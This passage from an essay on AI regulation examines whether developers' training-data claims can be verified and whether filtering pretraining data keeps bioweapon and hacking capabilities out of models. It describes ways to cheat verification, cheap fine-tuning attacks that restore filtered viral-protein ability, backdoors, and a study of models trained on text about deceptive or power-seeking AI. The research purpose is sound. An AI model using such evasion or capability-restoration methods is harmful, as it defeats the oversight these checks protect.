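The trace of a document is much clearer in a checkpoint saved just after the model has trained on it. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, use this fact in a method they call proof of training data. The developer gives a verifier a full record of the run, and the verifier looks for signs that it is false. For Tarn it would go like this:

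1. Before training, Tarn's software computes a hash of every document, a short string that changes completely if a single character of the document changes. It combines all the hashes, plus a random number that Tarn picks, into a seed.
2. The software uses the seed to generate the model's starting parameters and the order in which it will train on the documents.
3. During the run, Tarn saves checkpoints at regular intervals, as developers do anyway.
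4. Afterwards, Tarn gives the verifier the data, the code and settings, and the checkpoints. The verifier recomputes the seed, runs cheap tests on every segment between two checkpoints, and replays a few segments in full.

Without the seed, Tarn could train on the forbidden archive, then look for a clean set of documents, in some convenient order, that would appear to lead to the same model. The seed prevents this because swapping even one document produces an entirely different order, which the real checkpoints won't match. If Tarn changes its data partway through training, as the Llama Team did, it computes a new seed for the new batch of documents.

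One cheap test measures how far the parameters moved in each segment, because a sudden jump is suspicious. Another measures memorisation:

memorisation of a text = average loss on held-out texts − loss on this text

Suppose that at one checkpoint the average loss is 2.50 on held-out texts, which Tarn never trained on, and the loss on a certain document is 2.48. The document's memorisation is the difference, 0.02. At the next checkpoint the losses are 2.49 and 2.29, so its memorisation is 0.20. The jump suggests that Tarn trained on the document between those checkpoints, which matches its record. Choi and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-2, a small early model from OpenAI, and more clearly in a model with a billion parameters. The pattern fades as training goes on, which is consistent with the poor results of tests on finished models.

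To replay a segment, the verifier loads the checkpoint at its start, trains on the declared documents in the declared order, and compares the result with the checkpoint at its end. The two won't match exactly, because processors introduce tiny random differences. So the verifier calculates the error by dividing the distance between the two results by the average distance the parameters moved in the original run and the replay. If the parameters moved 10 units in each run and ended 0.5 units apart, the error is 5 per cent. The verifier has to decide beforehand how much error to tolerate.

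Choi and colleagues then tried to cheat their own method, mostly with a GPT-2 model of 124 million parameters. They joined the early checkpoints of one run to the late checkpoints of another, which would let a developer hide whatever it used early in the second run. The parameters jumped at the join, and the later checkpoints had not memorised the documents that supposedly came before. Blended checkpoints smoothed the jump but had memorised none of the declared text. The method also flagged segments when the researchers had left out as little as 5 per cent of the declared documents.

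Secretly adding data was harder to catch. The memorisation test is useless here because the verifier doesn't know which texts to try. When the researchers added 5 per cent computer code to one of the run's 18 segments, the parameters moved suspiciously far and a replay confirmed the mismatch. But they acknowledge that the method would miss a modest addition to a few segments, so it can't yet detect copyright violations.

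This limitation matters a great deal for rules on dangerous material. Suppose the virology archive holds 3 billion tokens, and Tarn's 1,000 checkpoints are 15 billion tokens apart. Spread evenly across training, the archive would add 3 million tokens to each segment, or 0.02 per cent. The smallest addition in the experiment was proportionally 250 times as large. Proof of training data could probably expose a developer that hid a tenth of its corpus, but nobody has shown that it could find an archive this small.

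The hashing and memorisation tests can use as little as 1.3 per cent of the compute of the original run if the verifier samples one document in a hundred. For Tarn that is 4.7 × 10^23 FLOP, about one and a half times what OpenAI used to train GPT-3. Replays use additional compute, and the verifier can only run them on hardware similar enough to Tarn's.

### Recording every update

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a method that leaves most of the work to the developer and checks much smaller steps, the individual updates to a model's parameters after each batch of text. The software records every update as it happens, storing a hash of the batch and a compact fingerprint of the parameters before and after. It links each entry to the previous one so that nobody can later remove or alter an entry without being detected. It also picks 1 per cent of the updates at random and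 replays them immediately.

Replaying a single update can reveal a very small discrepancy. If Tarn trains on 16 million tokens per update, a 3-billion-token archive fills about 188 updates, and a check that replays a random 1 per cent of updates has about a 15 per cent chance (0.99^188) of missing them all. Tarn could dilute the archive to a tenth of each affected batch, which would defeat the older method, but the archive would then affect 1,880 updates and the chance of escaping detection would fall to less than one in a hundred million. In their experiments, Liu and Sharma caught additions, removals and substitutions at close to the rates they had calculated, and they caught additions that Choi and colleagues' method missed.

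They also tested a subtler attack, in which a developer trains the model honestly and then alters it without changing its fingerprint. They couldn't find an alteration that both escaped detection and meaningfully changed the model's output.

The experiments covered models of 100 million to 2 billion parameters on one or two processors. Recording made training up to 19 per cent slower and used up to 11 per cent more memory. No one has tested whether a single update replays accurately enough on a cluster as large and failure-prone as Llama 3's. The method is also untested on mixture-of-experts models, because Liu and Sharma trained only models that use all their parameters for every token. The slowdown was smallest when the processors spent much of their time exchanging data, because the recording could run during the wait. Large clusters also spend much of their time exchanging data, so the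 slowdown might be smaller on them.

This method still requires some trust in the developer, because the recording software runs on the developer's own machines. Liu and Sharma scramble the software's code and assume that the developer can't forge or modify it. That may be reasonable for their main intended use, a university group that wants a place on a leaderboard. But a company with billions of dollars at stake could assign a large team to break the software's protection.

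Cryptographers are working on proofs that need no such assumption. With a zero-knowledge proof, Tarn could convince a regulator that it had followed a stated procedure without revealing the data or the parameters. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) write in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that proofs of training are substantially harder than proofs that a model gave a certain answer, and that the work so far consists of early prototypes. One system that Liu and Sharma cite takes up to a second per update for a model of 10 million parameters, and Tarn's model is 40,000 times larger.

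### Signed records and hardware counters

Software companies commonly use a simpler tool, a statement about a program that is signed with a cryptographic key and tied to the hash of the exact file. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes the same for models. The signed record would identify the data sets and training code, and list the main settings, the type of processor, and the run's start and end times. A hospital that downloads the model could confirm that the record belongs to that file and that nobody has changed either since the signing.

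The signing tools exist, but Tan and colleagues hadn't yet tested their system for models when they published the proposal. More importantly, a signature proves only who made a statement, so Tarn can sign a false one. The signature is still useful to a regulator because Tarn can't later deny having made the statement or replace it with a better one.

Compute is easier to check than data, because a large run occupies a building and uses a lot of electricity. Suppose Tarn reports 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. An auditor finds from billing records that it used 16,000 processors for 65 days, and tests show that each sustains about 4 × 10^14 operations a second:

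16,000 × (4 × 10^14) × 65 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 3.6 × 10^25

The report is plausible. If the bills covered 130 days, Tarn would have to explain how it used the other half. It might have used it for experiments or for serving customers, so the discrepancy alone would not prove a violation.

In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rates 20 ways of monitoring and controlling compute by how ready they are. Billing records from cloud companies and physical inspections of data centres are usable now. Power meters are also usable as a rough check, but they can't distinguish AI training from a climate simulation. Each cloud company's records cover only its own customers, so they don't cover a developer that owns its data centre. Ansari finds that the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical way to check them.

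Counters built into the chips could close that gap. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI processor, already counts its operations, but the counters are meant for debugging, and the chip's owner can get at them through its control software. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each chip in an enclosure with a second processor that monitors everything going in and out, and wipes its secret keys if anyone tries to open the enclosure. These second processors could then jointly certify that a training run stayed below a given number of FLOP, without revealing the exact figure or anything else about the model.

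Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but several technical problems remain and early versions may be less secure. Ansari says tamper-resistant counting still needs research and has no working prototype. He cites one estimate of 18 months to four years for development, then another four years before enough of the world's chips have it. On that estimate, enough chips would have it in 2032 at the earliest, even if the work started today.

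### What an accurate record leaves open

Even if all of this worked and a regulator knew exactly which 15 trillion tokens Tarn had used, it still wouldn't know whether they were safe to use. Inspectors couldn't read that much text, so the regulator would have to run a classifier, and classifiers make errors on rare material. It also isn't obvious what to look for. University virology textbooks are legal and ordinary, but a few hundred of them may teach a model much of what a regulator hoped to keep out by banning one archive.

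Reworded text is also hard to trace. A hash identifies only exact text, so if Tarn has another model reword the archive, a search for the original finds nothing. Synthetic data can hide its sources even when nobody intends to, because a record can show which model wrote the text but not what that model had learned from. Tan and colleagues add that integrity checks can't rule out a backdoor, which is harmful behaviour that a model shows only when it meets a rare trigger. A model could therefore contain a backdoor even if every entry in its record were accurate.

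These gaps are a reason not to rely on records alone to show that a model is safe. The gaps matter less when testing a specific claim, such as whether Tarn ran the filter it told the regulator it would run.

### Sending people in

Inspectors can ask about things a hash doesn't show, such as why half the compute went to a project missing from the report. Evaluators have begun to work inside AI companies with broad access to staff and internal data. The most extensive recent case is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models. It examined how fast Anthropic's models were improving. According to Bot Mutiny's news report *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and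 a half people full time. They held about fifteen interviews and looked at internal data, including data on training compute. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier rate, though they wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the published version, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative because, it said, the material could speed up other AI developers. METR was still allowed to publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether its findings depended on them. It also listed the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. The public therefore knows that the evidence exists and roughly what kind it is, but has to trust METR's reading of it. METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several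 plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure too.

The access did allow METR to question the company's account. For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR used a private version of the company's August report. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An outsider with only the public report would have had little basis for the second judgment.

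This is good evidence that a small team can examine a leading developer from the inside within three months. It is weaker evidence about auditing pretraining data, because METR was studying the pace of progress. A team of that size could perhaps check how a data filter worked and whether anyone had overridden it, but it would need a lot of automated help to check the filter's results.

METR also depends on companies for access. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says that the need for good working relationships affected its judgement. For example, METR set a relatively high bar for challenging redactions, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its assessment. An inspector with a legal right of entry would have less reason to hold back, and a confidential report to a regulator wouldn't need the same redactions.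 But a government may not be able to hire people as well qualified as METR's.

### Leeway, or a duty to keep records?

The argument from poor visibility is weaker if the state can improve visibility. Companies can clearly disclose more, since IBM answered every question about data and compute and the others could answer many more than they do. The state can also require companies to keep records, as it does with American meat processors, so that inspectors can check a process they would not otherwise see.

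The argument is stronger against a rule that depends on small quantities of text. No one has shown that an outsider could detect one forbidden archive in a training run as large as a leading developer's. Training Witnesses gives some reason to think this will change, but it does not yet provide a tool for doing it. The argument is weak against a duty to report compute, because bills, power meters and site visits already allow a rough check.

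A rule can also deter cheating without catching every cheat. Choi and colleagues assume that a developer lies only if it expects to get away with it. If keeping the archive saves Tarn $5 million, and an inspector has a one in ten chance of discovering it, then a fine of more than $50 million would make Tarn lose money on average by cheating. Such fines work on large companies with a lot to lose, but less well on a small firm that could go bankrupt or a developer abroad.

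Cost is a fair objection to only some of these measures. At $2 per processor-hour, Tarn's 65-day run costs about $50 million. The storage figure below assumes a price of $20 per terabyte per month and 1,000 checkpoints at 16 bytes per parameter, which is enough to restart training from any of them.

| Measure | Share of the run's cost | Cost to Tarn or the verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Store 1,000 checkpoints for a year | 3% | $1.5 million |
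| Hashing and memorisation tests | 1.3% | $0.65 million |
| Replay one segment in a hundred | 1% | $0.5 million |
| Record every update, at the highest slowdown measured | 19% | $9.5 million |

Requiring developers to record every update would be hard to justify until somebody has tried it on a large model. The other measures are affordable for Tarn. A developer could keep fewer checkpoints, but each replay would then take longer.

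The risks to trade secrets and security are harder to put a price on. Proof of training data requires the developer to reveal its data, code and parameters to the verifier, who could leak them. If the regulator keeps a copy, thieves could also steal the model from the regulator. Choi and colleagues suggest using a cluster that both sides trust and that is isolated from outside networks. The developer would normally hand over only hashes, and would load the matching data and parameters onto the cluster for the check. A law could go further and leave all the records with the developer, under seal, until a regulator has a specific reason to open them. That protects secrets well, but nobody would look at most of the records, and a developer who expects this may keep them badly.

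Even so, a duty to keep records would preserve information that could be lost if developers had leeway. Nobody can reconstruct the order of the data or a deleted checkpoint after the run. If researchers learn in 2028 that a certain data set teaches models something dangerous, a regulator will be able to find out which existing models were trained on it only if developers were already keeping hashes of their training data in 2026. Developers have little reason to keep these records voluntarily, since the records would also help anyone suing them over copyright.

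## Does leaving material out of pretraining data keep a capability out of the model?

Even if inspectors could confirm that Tarn had removed every forbidden document, this would protect people only if it made the finished model less dangerous. The model might infer the missing facts from related material, or a user might teach it those facts later. Researchers have tested filtering by comparing models trained on filtered and unfiltered versions of the same data. Filtering was effective at keeping specialised biological facts out of a model, but much less effective at keeping out the ability to hack.

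### How a filter works

Reading every document with a large model would be too expensive, so a modern filter usually makes two passes. The first searches for listed words, which takes very little compute. Documents with too few of these words go straight into the training data. A classifier scores the rest, and the developer discards those above a chosen threshold. This second pass keeps harmless documents that a word list alone would discard, as Google's word list did with C4.

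In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built such a filter for biological information that might help someone make a weapon. They used a language model to extract key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. About 8 per cent of the documents in the pretraining data contained at least two of these terms. They trained the classifier on about 198,000 examples, some labelled by experts. Running the whole filter took a day and a half on 80 processors, which would cost about $5,800 at $2 per processor-hour.

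Suppose a developer has one billion documents, and one million of them are harmful. The word list flags 97 per cent of the harmful documents and 8 per cent of the harmless ones. The classifier then checks the flagged documents and discards 98 per cent of the harmful ones and 12.5 per cent of the harmless ones. Together, the two passes remove about 95 per cent of all the harmful documents (0.97 × 0.98) and 1 per cent of all the harmless ones (0.08 × 0.125).

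| | Removed | Kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful documents | 950,000 | 50,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Harmless documents | 9,990,000 | 989,010,000 | 999,000,000 |
| All documents | 10,940,000 | 989,060,000 | 1,000,000,000 |

Harmless documents make up 91 per cent of what the filter removes, but the ones it removes are only 1 per cent of the corpus. The word list missed about 30,000 of the 50,000 harmful documents left behind, so a better classifier wouldn't catch those 30,000. The developer would need a longer word list, which would send more documents to the classifier and raise the cost.

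Filtering whole documents is also imprecise, since an article about hydroponic farming may contain a single sentence on *E. coli*. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) labelled individual tokens instead. They either let the model read the unwanted tokens without training it to predict them, or replaced those tokens with a blank. For the same loss of ability in the unwanted subject, filtering tokens did less damage to the model's ability in neighbouring subjects than filtering documents did.

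### Keeping out facts about dangerous biology

O'Brien and colleagues pretrained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, the last 50 billion in a midtraining stage. Each model took about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP by the usual rule of thumb, a fourteenth of GPT-3's training compute. One model trained on unfiltered data. The strictest filter removed every document that the word list flagged, without using the classifier. It removed 8.4 per cent of the pretraining documents and 9.4 per cent of the midtraining ones. A milder filter used the classifier on the midtraining documents and removed 5 per cent of them. The researchers repeated a little of the remaining text in the filtered data so that all the models trained on the same number of tokens.

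O'Brien and colleagues then gave the models WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that is fairly harmless in itself but related to biological weapons. Anyone who always picks the longest of the four answers scores 46 per cent, so the researchers dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. In a second version, they scored each answer separately, so that the model couldn't compare them. On this version, the filtered models did no better than chance. On the multiple-choice version, they did worse than the unfiltered model, though a post-training method called circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text, lowered scores slightly further. Filtering didn't measurably lower scores on tests of general knowledge, common sense or reading comprehension.

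This is strong evidence that a filter can keep a set of facts out of a model with little harm to its other abilities. But the unfiltered model had learned little biology either. To save money, the researchers stopped training once it passed 50 per cent on the original test, only a few points above the score from always picking the longest answer. A model that could really help someone make a weapon would need far more knowledge, as well as practical skills that multiple-choice questions don't measure.

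The researchers also tried to go further by adding false biology to the midtraining data, but this often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect the invented text made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran a related experiment in 2025, using classifiers to remove documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Rathi and Radford describe the filtering as effective and robust. The experiment is useful support because it covers more types of weapons than Deep Ignorance and comes from a company that trains leading models.

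### The cost of putting the knowledge back

Someone who downloads an open-weight model can train it on whatever the developer left out. O'Brien and colleagues simulated this attack by fine-tuning their models on the same 24,453 documents that had supplied the word list. Two passes through the documents took about 10,000 steps (updates to the parameters) and 305 million tokens. Earlier safeguards, added in post-training, had failed within several hundred steps. The filtered models resisted the attack better than any post-training safeguard in the comparison. Ordinary fine-tuning on Wikipedia text, without targeting biology, was enough to undo circuit breaking but had no effect on the filtered models.

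Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that a run of ten thousand steps takes about ten hours on a single H200 processor and costs $50. They therefore estimate that an attacker who already has suitable data could reverse the filter for under $100.

An attacker may not have the data, though. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the WMDP data and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and that truly dangerous material would probably be harder to collect, since it takes expertise to recognise and assemble. So the filter may mainly force an attacker to find an expert. That is a real obstacle for a lone amateur, who is most likely to need the model's help, but not for a state weapons programme, which already has experts.

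Maiwald and colleagues studied a case where this obstacle is missing. A protein language model learns from sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, much as a chatbot's base model learns from text. Biologists use such models to predict how a mutation will affect a protein, but somebody could misuse them to help design a dangerous virus. Developers already filter training data for this reason, and ESM3-open's data, for example, leaves out a large set of viral proteins. But most viral sequences are public, so an attacker can download what the developer removed.

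The team trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters on data with and without viral proteins. Filtering out these proteins made the models worse at several tasks involving them but barely changed performance on other proteins. The team then trained the filtered models on the missing sequences. Even at 3 billion parameters, restoring the lost ability took at most 2.4 × 10^19 FLOP and cost at most $79. By the usual rule of thumb, that much compute is about 0.4 per cent of the amount used in pretraining.

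The damage was also uneven across virus families. Most of the damage to the largest model was on retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, while the filter made almost no difference on mutations in the influenza family. The broadest filter removed 42 times as many entries as the narrowest, but its effect on a 650-million-parameter model was only 1.6 times as large. A regulator who judged this filter by how much data it removed, or by its average effect, could easily assume that it had weakened the model on flu when it barely had.

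Rathi and Radford's results suggest that the type of filter matters as well. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their baseline was an unfiltered model that had undergone unlearning, which is post-training meant to erase a subject. Restoring medical ability in their largest model took 13 times as many tokens after token filtering as after unlearning, but only 1.5 times as many after document filtering. Document filtering's advantage was much greater in Deep Ignorance. The two teams used different subjects, models and measures, so it isn't clear which figure a developer should expect.

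### Does filtering still work in larger models?

So far, researchers have mostly found that filtering works better on larger models, even though larger models learn more from each example and might be expected to piece together a missing subject from the fragments that remain. Rathi and Radford trained models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, and the gap between filtered and unfiltered models grew with size. Their largest token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the compute. For document filtering, the fraction was about one-thirtieth.

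The filtered models still improved with size, but the unfiltered models improved much faster because they could learn from the relevant material. Maiwald and colleagues found the same pattern in protein models. When they scaled the models from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the filtered model improved only 36 per cent as much as the unfiltered one at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but 99 per cent as much on other proteins.

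Rathi and Radford's filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. When asked about ordinary health problems, they wrote fluent nonsense, and one described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. Their biology scores fell slightly, and their scores in other subjects didn't change.

Assuming that this trend holds for the largest models would be risky. Tarn's planned run uses about 1,600 times as much compute as a Deep Ignorance model. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model could learn a dangerous skill from the few samples the filter misses. GPT-2 is an early example of this kind of learning. Its developers trained it on English web pages, but it picked up basic French from short French phrases on some of those pages.

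Rathi and Radford's best classifier disagreed with their reference labels on 11 per cent of tokens, and the filter quickly became less effective when they deliberately added more labelling errors. A developer can compensate by lowering the filter's threshold so that it discards more text. In their experiments, this removed more medical knowledge but also made the models worse at everything else. A large developer with plenty of data could tolerate that loss more easily than a small one.

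### When general skill replaces specific knowledge

A model that never learned a fact can still use it if someone supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions from the abstracts of scientific papers and put the relevant abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well because they could draw on the abstract. Models treated with circuit breaking resisted this attack, so the two safeguards complement each other. But no model, even with both safeguards, resisted an attacker who fine-tuned it and supplied the abstract.

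O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this matters less than it seems, since a person who can find the right paper could read it without the model's help. That is reasonable for a single fact in an abstract, but less convincing for a capable model with a search tool, which could find 50 papers, compare their methods and explain why an experiment failed. Filtering does not remove the reading and reasoning skills needed to do this.

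Hacking is an even harder case because it depends heavily on general skill. The developer Moonshot AI tried to limit this ability in Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company had noticed its model getting better at exploiting software flaws as post-training grew, although nobody had set out to teach it this. Moonshot traced the ability to security-related text in the midtraining data and security tasks in reinforcement learning. It removed both and kept the ordinary programming material.

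Moonshot then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model received the program, its source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to take control of the program. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports the scores:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
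| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent. They also brought its score below that of DeepSeek's model. This served Moonshot's stated aim of not extending what freely available models can do. But training had raised the score by 57 points and the cuts removed fewer than ten, so the released model still solved well over twice as many tasks as its predecessor.

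British and American government evaluators tested that predecessor, K3, in the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They concluded that it could already attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself once someone had directed it and given it initial access, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Anyone could download the stronger successor, K3.1 Pro, by 5 November 2026, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*.

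This is an imperfect test of filtering pretraining data. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as a post-trained version of K3, so it kept whatever K3 had learned about security earlier in pretraining. Filtering from the start might have reduced the capability more. Moonshot also changed the midtraining data and the reinforcement learning together, so its figures can't separate the two effects.

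A developer could remove every hacking manual from the pretraining data and still produce a model that finds security flaws, because the model would learn to read code from millions of harmless programs. Finding a flaw requires understanding what the code does and noticing where it could do something its author didn't intend, which is much the same as what programmers do when they look for ordinary bugs. To keep the model from learning this skill, the developer would have to remove so much code that the model could no longer program well, and programming is one of the main things customers pay for.

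Dangerous biology depends more on particular facts. A model can't deduce the result of a virus experiment if it depends on details of the virus that nobody could guess. But planning and interpreting experiments are general skills, and related data can make up for some of what was removed. Maiwald and colleagues trained their filtered 3-billion-parameter model further on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, which a virus filter would leave in place. The correlation between its predictions and the measured effects of mutations in viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63 per cent of the original gap with the unfiltered model. On a separate set of viral measurements, the same training closed 33 per cent of the gap.

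### Which capabilities a filter can withhold

Filtering is most likely to work when a capability depends on specialised facts that appear in few sources and that a model can't easily deduce. Little-known methods for altering viruses fit this description, but hacking doesn't, and neither does persuasion, which a model could learn from almost any writing. O'Brien and colleagues also doubt that filters can prevent toxic language or a willingness to comply with harmful requests, because these tendencies don't require precise knowledge.

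Filtering also removes useful knowledge. A model that can't discuss dangerous viruses is less helpful to someone developing a vaccine. The developer of a closed model can get around this by offering the filtered version to the public and a more knowledgeable one to approved researchers. Rathi and Radford think a developer could add the missing material later without retraining from scratch. An open-weight developer can't limit the fuller version to approved researchers, because anyone can download it once it is published.

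Even so, filtering matters most for open-weight models. The developer can't withdraw a published copy, and anyone running it can leave off the outer filters and cheaply undo most post-training safeguards. Filtering the training data is one of the few safeguards that remain in the copy. It would also help if someone stole a closed model, which answers part of Howard's argument that trying to control the spread of models is futile. A thief who got Tarn's base model would still have to find the missing material and train on it.

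Cost is a weak argument against a legal duty to filter out material on biological weapons. Running the Deep Ignorance filter on Tarn's 15 trillion tokens would cost about $160,000, or 0.3 per cent of the price of the training run. The stronger objection is the lack of published evidence that such a filter makes a leading model substantially less useful to an attacker. Legislators would also have to define what to remove, and researchers have so far used convenient stand-ins for dangerous material, such as medicine and a public test. Under a badly drafted law, developers could end up removing much ordinary virology while a user with a search tool could still find the dangerous parts.

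On this evidence, regulators should recommend that developers filter out a narrow set of biological methods, and strongly recommend it to anyone about to publish a capable model's parameters. The case for requiring developers to remove hacking material is much weaker, because Moonshot's cuts left most of the hacking ability in place and security staff need the same knowledge to defend their systems.

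Regulators have a better case for requiring open-weight developers to report what they filtered and how well it worked. O'Brien and colleagues found that none of the developers who mentioned filtering for harmful content had explained precisely what it removed, how, or with what effect. Moonshot has since shown that a company can publish a comparison with and without its filtering. Developers could make such a comparison with smaller models. Training two models of the size used in Deep Ignorance, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data, would cost about $63,000 at the processor speed and price assumed for Tarn. The results wouldn't prove that the filter worked at full scale, but they would show if it failed even on a small model, before Tarn had spent $50 million on the full run.

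## Can later training correct what pretraining put in?

Data filtering mostly affects what a model knows. Ohm is more concerned with how it behaves, such as whether it is biased or abusive. He advises leaving such faults for post-training, which works only if post-training can remove them.

Sceptics often conflate three increasingly strong claims: that pretraining influences how the finished model behaves, that this influence persists after normal post-training, and that developers can't remove it at an acceptable cost. Only the third would refute Ohm. He never assumes that base models behave well, so he can accept the first, and he can accept the second as long as better post-training would fix the faults that survive.

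### Ohm's case study of bias

Lawyers writing about older kinds of AI usually recommended cleaning the training data, on the principle of "garbage in, garbage out". Ohm suspects this is bad advice for generative models. He relies partly on *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data* (Wang and Russakovsky, 2023), a study of image models. It examined false associations between a task and a personal trait (a hypothetical model might recognise doctors partly by whether the person is a man) and groups with too few examples in the data. Fine-tuned models could inherit both kinds of bias from pretraining, but fairly small changes to the fine-tuning data corrected them, often with almost no loss of accuracy.

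This is encouraging, but it may not hold for chatbots. A fine-tuned image model usually has one task, so its developer knows where to look for bias. People use a chatbot for thousands of tasks, and it may be fair in ranking job applicants but not in writing school reports.

Ohm also cites opposing research, in which language models did better on ability tests when developers had dealt with bias in pretraining. Other work, however, suggests that removing biased examples from the pretraining data makes bias harder to correct later, because fine-tuning then has a less clear target. He concludes that it is "too early to state definitively" which stage is better, and expects developers to use both, removing some of the worst data before pretraining.

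### How toxic data can make a model easier to correct

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the idea of keeping bad data, using toxicity (abusive or hateful language) instead of bias. They pretrained billion-parameter models on about 20 billion tokens of C4, the corpus Google had cleaned with a word list. They added posts from 4chan, a web forum known for abuse, in amounts up to 25 per cent of the data.

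They then tried several corrections: prompting the model to be respectful, fine-tuning it on good answers, and preference training, which trains it to favour the better of two answers. They also tried steering, which leaves the parameters alone and shifts the model's internal computations away from toxicity as it writes. The scores below run from 0 to 100, and higher means more toxic.

| Correction | Trained on clean data | Trained with 10% 4chan |
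|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning on good answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The model trained on some 4chan posts was more toxic than the clean model at first, but less toxic after every correction. Strong steering badly damaged the model, raising its loss on ordinary web text from 2.62 to 3.23. Weak steering raised it only to 2.65, so that result is more useful. With steering, toxicity was lowest when 4chan made up 10 per cent of the training data. It rose again at larger shares, but stayed below the clean model's.

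Li and colleagues' explanation is about how a model stores concepts. A concept such as toxicity corresponds roughly to a direction in the space of the model's internal values. Because a model has more concepts than that space has dimensions, some of these directions overlap. The researchers measure the overlap like this:

entanglement of concept i = the largest |v_i · v_j| over all other concepts j

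A feature such as toxicity can be represented inside a model as an arrow of length one. The dot product of two such arrows is 0 if they are at right angles and 1 if they point the same way. If toxicity and medical vocabulary had a dot product of 0.8, pushing the model one step away from toxicity would also push it 0.8 of a step away from medical vocabulary. In a toy model that had to fit 12 features into four dimensions, a rare feature overlapped heavily with others, but the overlap fell sharply once the training data contained more examples of it. So a model that has seen plenty of abuse may represent it more separately, which would let engineers suppress it without disturbing much else. The evidence for this in larger models is indirect. After training on 4chan, simple classifiers could detect toxicity from the models' internal values slightly more accurately.

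This supports Ohm on toxicity, at least for closed models. A user of an open-weight model can switch the steering off, which leaves a more toxic model than one trained on clean data. The experiment also covered only small models and one fault. Li and colleagues leave open whether dishonesty works the same way, and they didn't test whether further training brings the toxicity back.

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, using models of 1.7 billion parameters trained on 600 billion tokens. The base model trained only on safe text was the most likely to complete harmful requests. The others were also trained on examples of refusals and on harmful web pages that the researchers had rewritten to explain the danger. It isn't clear whether the safe-only model did worse because it had seen no harmful material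 or because it had seen no refusals.

### Does text about misbehaving AI make models misbehave?

The web contains a lot of science fiction and safety research about AI systems that deceive people or seize power. A base model learns to predict this text, and some researchers worry that a model told it is an AI assistant will behave like the AI systems in that text.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* with four models of 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. One model used unfiltered data, and another used data with most text about AI removed. The other two used unfiltered data plus synthetic documents, about 1 per cent of the total, which showed AI systems in difficult situations misbehaving for one model and behaving well for the other. They then gave the models 4,174 questions with two possible answers. One question was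 whether the model would make its successor loyal to the developers' goals or to its own.

| Training data | Bad answers, situations covered by the synthetic documents | Bad answers, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Guessing would give bad answers half the time, and the unfiltered model did only slightly better. Adding documents about misbehaving AI raised its rate of bad answers to about half on one set of questions and didn't change it on the other, which is weak evidence that such documents make models worse. The filtered model's results are stronger evidence because it gave far fewer bad answers, although the filter also removed a lot of harmless text about AI. The clearest result is that examples of good behaviour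 helped, even in situations they didn't cover.

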